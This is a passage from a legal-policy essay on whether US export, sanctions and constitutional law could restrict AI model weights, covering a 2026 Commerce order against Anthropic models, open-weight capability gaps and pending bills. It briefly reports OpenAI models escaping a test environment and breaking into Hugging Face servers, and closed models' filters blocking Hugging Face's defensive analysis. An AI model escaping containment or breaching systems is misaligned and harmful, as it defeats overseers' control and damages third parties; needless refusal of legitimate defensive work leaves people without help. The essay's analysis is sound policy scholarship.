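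The exemption makes sense if the rule was meant to stop foreign rivals from buying or stealing American companies' secrets, but much less sense if it was meant to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, who can download a published file as easily as anyone else. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since controlling them would have achieved little.

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches that help explain this choice. Officials can restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do, or they can restrict any model with a sensitive ability. The 2025 rule leaned toward the first approach. Hoefer points out that the second is easier to administer, because officials don't need to know what every other model in the world can do. The second approach also lets them act before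 a dangerous ability has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive, so this approach could justify controlling almost all of them.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule. It said the rule had stifled American innovation. The rescission removed the only category written for weights, but the Commerce Department could still restrict a particular model by letter.

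### Weapons data under the arms rules

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) could cover the weights of some specialized models. The weights of a model a contractor trained to guide a torpedo would probably qualify as technical data. A chatbot's weights probably would not, because no weapon requires them, and *Edler* limited the term to data closely tied to specific articles on the Munitions List.

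The State Department could try to add a class of powerful models to that list. Courts generally can't review what belongs on it, as the court held in Philip Karn's encryption case, so a developer would have to rely mainly on constitutional claims. The arms rules also have a narrower exclusion for public information than the EAR. They list particular ways information can enter the public domain, such as sale at bookstores and availability in public libraries.

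It is easier to show that a model's outputs can be technical data. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that both sets of rules define controlled information by its use, whether an engineer or a computer produced it. The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the article, tested models from four leading American developers with help from a specialist who had done export classification for the State Department. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data for at least one category of weapons. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to defeat the models' safeguards. They did not build anything to check the answers, so much of the information may have been wrong.

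A model's answer is not exempt from export law merely because the model learned from public text. Scattered public facts can add up to something nobody has published, as the government argued against Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Just Security adds that an answer written for one user is not a publication, even if anyone can use the model.

For a closed model, the article treats the company that runs it as the exporter of its answers. The company may be liable for civil penalties even if a user tricked the model. The article sets aside open-weight models, and its reasoning doesn't apply well to them. When somebody in Shanghai runs a downloaded model on her own computer, no American company sends her the answer. The government would have to argue that, by uploading the file, the developer exported every answer the model could give.

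That argument conflicts with a rule Commerce issued in 2016. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the department explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. Weights that could produce a controlled design on request seem to offer only potential access. The Atomic Energy Act is broader here because it covers anything "incorporating" Restricted Data. The EAR would therefore reach published weights less easily than nuclear law would, even if the model could produce the same dangerous information.

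### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to selected organizations. On June 12, it received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a license to provide either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Electronic Frontier Foundation later mistakenly called the letter an executive order. The department acted after hearing of a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass minor.

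Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but disagreed with the decision. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process.

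In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warned that customers could also have compliance problems, for example if an American company had built Fable 5 into its software and a foreign employee's question reached the model automatically.

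Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. According to the Harvard essay, the letter cited two provisions that fit the order poorly. One of them, Section 744.22 of the regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses and users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered every foreign person, even a Canadian student in Ohio, and did not specify which military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent.

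The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, is a better basis for the order. It allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. But it applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency review, so a challenger could ask whether any such review had covered these models.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23 in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers working from Canada. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential." It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary ruling to stop enforcement in the meantime. Anthropic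 did not join the suit.

Legion started at a disadvantage because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual provisions for judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger generally has to argue that the department had no statutory authority at all or that it violated the Constitution. Legion argued in its complaint that the order exceeded "every source of statutory authority" on which it could rest, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

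The government began easing the controls three days after the suit, on June 26, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected organizations, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The department lifted the controls on both models on the evening of June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

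*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported the terms from a letter by Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Axios noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concern about foreign users.

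No court is known to have ruled on the order's legality. The government would probably now argue that Legion's case is moot because the order no longer exists. Legion could reply that the department has reserved the right to reinstate the order. The encryption cases of the 1990s also ended without a final answer after officials changed the rules.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Legion's case depended on whether a company exports a model by letting a foreigner use it. The Harvard essay concludes that it probably does not. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In the 2016 rule, the department explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily release the technology inside it. The department also treated cloud computing, in which customers run programs on somebody else's machines, as a service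 outside the EAR.

The government's best reply probably relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model enough questions to train another model with similar abilities on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. A skilled person can sometimes do that, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export.

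The comparison helps Anthropic, but it isn't conclusive. The drafters of the regulations expressly excluded object code but have made no such decision about AI models. Distillation also works through the service itself, without opening a file. Even so, distillation is a weak basis for the June order, because concern about it would justify limits on customers who send suspiciously large numbers of questions, but not cutting off a foreign nurse who asks for help with a cover letter.

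Rozenshtein considers another theory, that the model's answers are the exports. If a foreign user asks for help with a cyberattack and the model supplies it, the answer may be controlled technology, and the company has clearly released it. This theory avoids the difficulty about access, but it covers only some of the model's answers. He concludes that a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block dangerous answers. The Harvard essay objects that the letter named the two models, not particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone make.

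A House vote also suggests that current law does not treat remote access as an export. Rozenshtein points out that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered them. But one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

On the whole, the Harvard essay has the better reading of the regulations. Rozenshtein does not really disagree, since he calls the legal framework "facially plausible" but doubts that it extends to all remote use. Both would object less to a control on the weights themselves, but that control would barely have affected Fable 5's users because the weights never left Anthropic's servers.

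### A letter to an open developer

The June order resolves very little about publishing weights. It is doubtful that a hosted model is exported at all. The published exclusion in section 734.7 offers no help with a hosted model, because millions of people could use Fable 5 but none of them could copy it and pass it on. The essay therefore seems mistaken in calling the section a "plausible out" for Anthropic. When a developer publishes weights, the file plainly goes abroad, and the exclusion is the developer's main defense. So even if Legion had won, an open developer might still need a license, and a ruling for the government would not have shown that officials can stop an upload.

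Suppose a company plans to publish a model on Friday and receives an "is informed" letter on Thursday. The file is still private, so the EAR apply, and the letter could stop the company from sending a copy to a customer in Singapore. The company would argue that uploading the file to a public site publishes it, which ends the department's authority. The department would answer that the first copy to reach a foreign server was exported while the file was still subject to the EAR.

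The company has the stronger argument, since otherwise the exclusion would never protect the first person to publish anything. The 2025 rule also exempted published weights without requiring developers to ask for permission first. But few executives would want to test that argument, because willful violations of export law carry up to twenty years in prison. The letter could therefore work as a prior restraint even if it had no legal force against publication. Like the encryption licenses that the *Bernstein* panel condemned, it would give the developer no quick way to get a judge's review.

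The timing of an order matters much more for an open developer than for a closed one. Anthropic obeyed the June order by switching off its service, and could switch it back on when the department relented. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, notes that orders issued after a model's release may fail, particularly for open models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that export controls can still work for open models only "at the right chokepoints."

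Officials may also be able to limit a model's release without an order. In late June, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers after the government asked it to. A company that sells access can agree to such a request and expand the release later. If it gives the weights away instead, it can delay publication but cannot limit it to part of the world, because anyone who downloads the file can share it.

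### Emergency powers and the Berman Amendment

If export law proved too narrow, the President might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis for many American sanctions. It covers a wide range of transactions with foreigners, and the Treasury Department has already used it to keep some cloud services from Russia. But IEEPA contains a limit on emergency orders that the Export Control Reform Act does not.

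The Berman Amendment, which Congress first passed in 1988, bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate "directly or indirectly" the export of information or informational materials. It applies regardless of format, and its examples include films, photographs and compact disks. In 2020 two federal trial judges temporarily blocked restrictions on TikTok under IEEPA, partly because people used the app to share such materials. The amendment has exceptions, including one for items already controlled on national security grounds under an export statute that Congress has since replaced.

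Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. The Harvard essay considers this arguable. However, the sanctions rules protect only materials that already exist, and a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it. Published weights fit that requirement better, because the file is complete before anyone downloads it. The government would reply that a working tool does not become information just because it consists of numbers. A court interpreting the statute would then face much the same dispute about function and expression that arises under the First Amendment.

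The amendment would not help much against another letter like the one in June, because that letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act and the amendment limits only powers under IEEPA. It matters mainly if a court rejects the export theory, because the government would then have difficulty using emergency powers instead.

### Major questions

Legion's broadest argument relied on the major questions doctrine. The company said Congress had never clearly given the executive branch power over AI models. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act to move power companies away from coal.

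Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, considers this Legion's most consequential argument. He calls the doctrine central to *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the February 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA. That probably overstates the doctrine's role, because only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

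The government would also have a stronger statutory basis than it had for the tariffs. IEEPA doesn't mention tariffs, while the Export Control Reform Act expressly covers technology exports and directs the Commerce Department to control emerging technologies. Requiring a license before a company sends private weights to a foreign laboratory would be a fairly normal use of that power. The government would certainly also cite Justice Brett Kavanaugh's argument that the major questions doctrine should not apply to national security and foreign affairs.

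A ban on publication would be much more vulnerable. A developer barred from posting a file where foreigners can download it has no practical way to give it to the American public either, so a rule about foreign trade would restrict what software Americans can have. The department would be claiming that power after years of not regulating most published material, and the Court has been suspicious when an agency suddenly claims new authority under an existing law.

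Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only "a narrow path" to regulating open-weight models. Congress could remove the doubt about the government's authority by mentioning published weights in a statute. But the government could then no longer describe the burden on publication as a side effect of controlling trade, and a court would have to consider whether the First Amendment allows that burden.

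## Whether a ban could work once copies exist

A court could strike down even a statute that clearly covers published weights, because a judge reviewing a limit on speech asks whether it reduces the harm the government fears. That is hard to show when anyone can download a similar model from a Chinese company.

### Why effectiveness is a legal question

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that its rule will relieve a real harm "in a direct and material way," in the Supreme Court's words from *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), a case about cable television. Strict scrutiny demands more. In *Brown*, the video game case, the industry's rating system already kept many violent games away from children, and Justice Scalia wrote that the government has no compelling interest in each extra percentage point by which a law advances its goals.

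The Court is also reluctant to let the government punish people for repeating what is already public. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a Florida sheriff's department left a report in its press room that included a rape victim's name. A trainee reporter copied the report, and the newspaper printed her name even though a state statute prohibited it. A jury awarded her about $100,000, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that punishing a newspaper for spreading information that is already available is unlikely to protect anyone's privacy. He also objected that the statute covered only the mass media, so a neighbor could have spread the name maliciously without breaking the law.

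*Florida Star* would most help someone the government tried to punish for reposting a weights file that thousands of people already had. It would help the developer of a new model less, since a new file is not public just because another public file can do similar things. The Court also declined to hold that the First Amendment always protects the publication of true information.

A closer precedent for the new model is *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), about a federal law against commercial websites that let children see sexual material. The Court kept the law on hold by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy noted that about 40 percent of such material came from abroad, where the law would not stop it, and that American publishers could move overseas. Filtering software on a family's computer would work on foreign sites too and would restrict less speech.

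Judges have been more forgiving when the government invokes national security. In Philip Karn's encryption case, Judge Richey refused to consider whether foreigners could already get the same algorithms. In *TikTok*, the Supreme Court rejected the complaint that Congress had ignored other apps that collect Americans' data, reasoning that Congress may deal with one part of a problem at a time. Both rulings applied intermediate scrutiny, so foreign copies would threaten a ban on weights much more if a court applied strict scrutiny.

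### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covered two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

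The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests. It also warns that the estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large advances that two closed models made in April 2026.

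The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, tested V4-Pro on a broader set of abilities and put it about eight months behind. Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, is based on the newer GLM-5.3.

The gap in general ability looks smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a combined index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures leave out models that laboratories have built but not released, so the true lag is probably longer.

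Together, the estimates suggest that a dangerous ability in a new closed model will appear in a downloadable one about three to eight months later, unless something slows the developers of open models.

### Kimi K3 and Washington's reaction

Moonshot, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and said it would release the weights on July 27. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

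K3 was less impressive at hacking. A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about twenty hours, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so on about 20 of the flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

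When Moonshot released K3's weights, K3 replaced GLM-5.2 as the best open model at hacking, but it was well behind the closed models.

The White House was mainly concerned about theft. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if distillation amounted to theft of American intellectual property, sanctions were possible, as was a place on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign parties that Americans generally need a license to supply. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, notes that both accusations are about how Moonshot obtained Fable's answers and Nvidia's chips, not the publication of weights. That would matter in court, because a ban on downloading K3 does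 little to stop the next company from distilling an American model.

Officials also considered an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) said in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it." That may have been premature, because Sharma described the sanctions and the hosting order as still under consideration early that month.

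### NTIA's test from 2024

The government had studied the question two years earlier, under President Biden, in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency received 332 public comments and decided to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what already exists. A risk counted only if it met three conditions:

- it is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are private;
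- it is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines and smaller AI models;
- it comes from future models, over and above those whose weights are already public.

The last condition is there because nobody can take back a released file. A restriction therefore works best on models that are still private. But NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

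NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Its assessment of the danger is now out of date. In 2024 it found that no model helped people make biological or chemical weapons any more than the internet did, but by 2025 the leading laboratories were reporting that their models often answered biology questions better than human experts. Its test, which compares the help a model gives with what people can already get elsewhere, is less dated and closely resembles what a judge would ask about effectiveness.

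### Would a ban only move publication abroad?

On July 24, technology companies answered the White House with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia organized it, and Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later (Masnick, 2026), but Anthropic did not.

The signers concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas," and argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Many signers have a commercial interest in the outcome because they sell chips or computing services to people who run open models.

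An incident that same month supports the point about defenders. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face asked closed models to help analyze the attack, but their safety filters blocked the request. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

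An American ban might leave the public with the same choice of dangerous models, which is a stronger argument against it than the letter's warning that innovation might move abroad. When Amazon released Ergo's weights on December 1, anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher on Raschka's index. Unless Ergo was better at something dangerous that the index does not measure, a ban on publishing it would have withheld nothing from a terrorist or a foreign army. R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls the ability or only who can use it easily.

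The same problem affects closed models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the June order against Anthropic was hard to sustain while comparable abilities remained available elsewhere.

However, this argument depends on foreign developers continuing to publish, and Beijing may not let them. Sharma and Uren both cite reports that the Chinese government is considering export controls on its companies' most advanced weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Webster notes that President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech, and concludes that China has not decided how to balance them. If Beijing closed its best models, an American ban would achieve much more. A court would have to judge the ban on the evidence at the time, which could change within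 a year.

### What a delay is worth

A ban that will eventually fail may still be worthwhile if people make use of the delay. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January that is better at hacking than any other, and wants to publish it immediately. If AISI's estimate holds, someone else will publish an equally capable model between May and August, so a ban would delay public access to that capability by four to seven months. If the company waits until May to publish, the ban would delay access by three months at most.

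A delay of four months could be very valuable if software companies spent it repairing the flaws that the model can find. It would be worth less against a new pathogen, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. The government would need evidence that defenders would use the time, and it would have to move faster than courts usually do. The order against *The Progressive* lasted six months, until a newspaper published much the same information, and Defense Distributed's gun files stayed offline for about five years. An order that long against a model would probably outlast the reason for it.

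### Controlling hosts, companies and computing power

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Whether a ban could work depends on whom the government wants to stop.

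A ban would be easiest to enforce against companies that host models. The largest open models need far more computing power than most people own, so many users rent it from a data center. An American host can comply with an order to remove a model or to screen what people ask it. K3's license also requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, which gives the Treasury a transaction it could prohibit. A bank or hospital would also obey a rule against using Chinese models, because it has a reputation to protect and lawyers to advise it.

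These measures are much less effective against criminals, who can use a foreign host or their own machines. Price is not much of an obstacle. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model from late 2025 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but at that price a buyer could afford many attempts.

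Stout expects restrictions on services and transactions to have the best chance in court, which seems right if the government wants to reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers. If the government says it wants to prevent mass killings, a judge could fairly ask why the rule mainly affects people with no such plans.

Computing power is a better target because every developer needs a lot of it to train the next model. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict China's remote access to advanced computing power (Kurland, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, 2026). Such a rule cannot recall K3, but it may delay K3's successors. It also raises few First Amendment problems because it does not restrict what anyone may publish.

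Its effectiveness is uncertain too. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot got around the chip controls through Thailand. Stout cites a study of the 2007 American export controls on China, which found that they reduced imports of the controlled goods at first but also led the affected Chinese firms to spend more on research and file more patents. An essay in Just Security goes further, describing the whole strategy of controlling chokepoints as increasingly suited to "a world that no longer exists."

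Even so, chip controls could weaken the legal case for banning publication. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated such a ban and that a protectionist one would not address his most serious security concerns. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that he preferred limits on chip exports, action against distillation and safety tests for powerful models, whether open or closed. Under strict scrutiny, a developer could argue that each of these is a less restrictive way to achieve the government's aim. But a safety test prevents harm only if someone has the power to block the release of a model that fails, so that alternative could also restrict publication.

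### Foreign publishers and American readers

If a ban applied only to American developers, Americans could still easily download Moonshot's weights. To prevent that, the government would have to stop Americans from receiving foreign weights.

Moonshot itself probably could not object under the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under it. But an American who wants the file could sue on her own behalf, as Corliss Lamont did in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* when the Post Office held back his copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine. The Court held without dissent that merely requiring him to return a card to get the magazine violated his rights. Justice Brennan wrote in a separate opinion that the case would have been harder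 if Lamont had relied on the rights of the foreign government that produced it.

A rule that made Americans register before downloading K3 would be much like Lamont's card, and a complete ban on downloads would burden them more. The Berman Amendment, which limits emergency powers, protects imports of informational materials as well as exports. The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a listed company, not what they download from it. Sharma doubts that a download ban would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems, works through the government's own purchasing.

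*Lamont* is a limited precedent for weights, because nobody doubted that a magazine was speech. If a court decided that weights are a tool, the government could treat K3 more like an imported machine, though it would still have trouble stopping individual downloads. If weights are speech, a ban that covers only American publishers may achieve too little to survive in court, while one that also covers foreign files restricts what Americans may receive.

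### Leading the published models or matching them

The government's case is strongest against a model that is clearly more dangerous than any already published. Suppose K3 had been American and CAISI had finished its tests four days before the planned release, as it did in July. The government could have given a judge specific evidence of the danger publication would add, because K3 got six steps further through the simulated attack than GLM-5.2 and sometimes completed it. That evidence would not prove that the added danger justified a ban, especially as K3 was far less capable than the best closed models.

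A judge could also tailor an order to such a model. The order might last a fixed number of weeks, while software companies repaired the flaws the tests had revealed, and end early if someone else published an equally capable model.

If the model only matches what people can already download, the government can show much less harm from its release. The developer would cite *Florida Star* and *Ashcroft* and argue that the ban would not relieve any harm in a direct and material way. The government would probably have to rely on the deference that Richey showed in Karn's case, or on NTIA's warning that existing dangers don't excuse new ones. That warning is sensible advice to developers, who could otherwise each excuse a release by pointing to the last one, but it is a weaker reason to suppress speech, because the public would be no safer if the developer obeyed the ban.

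Whether two models match depends on what the court compares. A model could have an ordinary overall score and still be better than any other published model at designing toxins. Or it might match its rivals in ability but run on a laptop, so its users could avoid the data centers that officials can reach. The government should be able to rely on either difference if it has evidence.

A secrecy law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act would ignore these distinctions and restrict the leading model and the matching one alike, because the Act makes no exception for public facts. Congress could reduce the problem by ending the secrecy once a comparable model is available abroad. Officials would then have to test foreign models continually, much as the British and American institutes tested K3 within a week of its announcement.

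## What current proposals would restrict and how they would fare in court

Congress is not considering a nuclear-style secrecy law for AI models. The leading bills of 2026 would make developers test or audit their most powerful models, and most would let the government block a dangerous one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI as of December 4: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

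None of the three is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a planned release of weights |
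|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced in the Senate | Licenses: no release of an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Discussion draft | Delays release for government testing, then allows a ban on a particular model |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Introduced in July, since revised | Requires audits and reports, with a power to block dangerous models |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Discussion draft from June | Mainly requires reports and audits |
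| Anthropic's draft | Circulated privately; company revising it | Allows a ban on a particular model, by court order |
| ATOMIC Act (Maloy, Jacobs) | Introduced in the House | Studies nuclear risks, which may delay release |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Announced in July | Allows shutdown orders, which work badly on published weights |

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the proposal closest to the licensing systems that courts examined in the film and encryption cases. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would test the models. If publishing weights counts as a release and weights are speech, the act would be a prior restraint. Its survival in court would then depend heavily on how clear its standards are, how long officials may take to decide, and how quickly a developer can get a judge to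 review a refusal.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even within the company. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Rep. Sara Jacobs described a narrower emergency power, for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger," in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case also required immediate harm, so a court would find an order based on that standard much easier to uphold than one based on a general judgment that a model is too risky.

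The act's liability rules might discourage open releases more than its testing rules would. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. A company that has published a model's weights can't monitor or correct other people's copies, and users may have retrained the copy that caused the harm. If developers were liable for every copy, few companies with much money to lose would publish a capable model, even though the act didn't forbid it.

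Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills but object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. If that holds, open models would match today's best closed models at hacking well before the testing rules began. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, so it would be the main way to stop an upload during the first 18 months.

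None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although an earlier Senate draft, reported in September, would have (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The change matters a lot for open models because a developer can't easily publish a file in 49 states and withhold it from the fiftieth. If California required a license, a developer there would in practice need one to publish anywhere.

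### Reports and audits

The clearest legislative text on publishing weights is in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft from June. It defines an AI model as the set of weights that turns inputs into outputs. "Deploying" a model includes letting a third party copy or modify it, so posting the weights online would count. The draft also lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company already selling access to a model might therefore have to assess it again before releasing the weights.

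But the developer's main duty would be to publish information. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a developer would have to issue a transparency report before or when it deployed a new or substantially modified model. Large developers would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that met these requirements could still publish its model's weights the same day. Mandatory reports raise a separate First Amendment question about compelled speech.

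The draft's definitions would leave out some of the releases that worry officials most. The draft covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $50 million in annual revenue. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train and publish such a model without having any obligations under the draft. The draft also counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directed a downloaded model step by step might therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it did.

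For weapons, the draft counts only assistance that "is not publicly available," an exception the Atomic Energy Act lacks. If anyone can already download a model that gives certain advice about pathogens, the developer of a later model could argue that the advice is publicly available. Officials would then have to show what the later model adds, much as a court reviewing a ban might require.

The draft's sponsors soon turned to a narrower bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan. The bill would require large developers to follow a published safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and to undergo an annual independent audit, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act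 Section by Section* (2026). The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July bill's emergency power applied only to catastrophic risk, which the bill defined partly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. It would still let the government block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. It would therefore burden most developers less, but a decision to block a model might be harder to defend in court, because a judge would want to know what rule the model had broken.

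### Anthropic's draft and the word "imminent"

Anthropic's draft bill would set a much higher bar for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk. Commerce would then have to ask a judge to block the release, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026).

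This proposal is the most cautious about restraining speech. It requires the government to go to court, specifies which harms qualify and comes close to Stewart's requirement that the damage be immediate. But the government would find it hard to prove that most published weights pose an "imminent" harm, especially those of a model that helps design pathogens, because its users would still have to do lengthy laboratory work.

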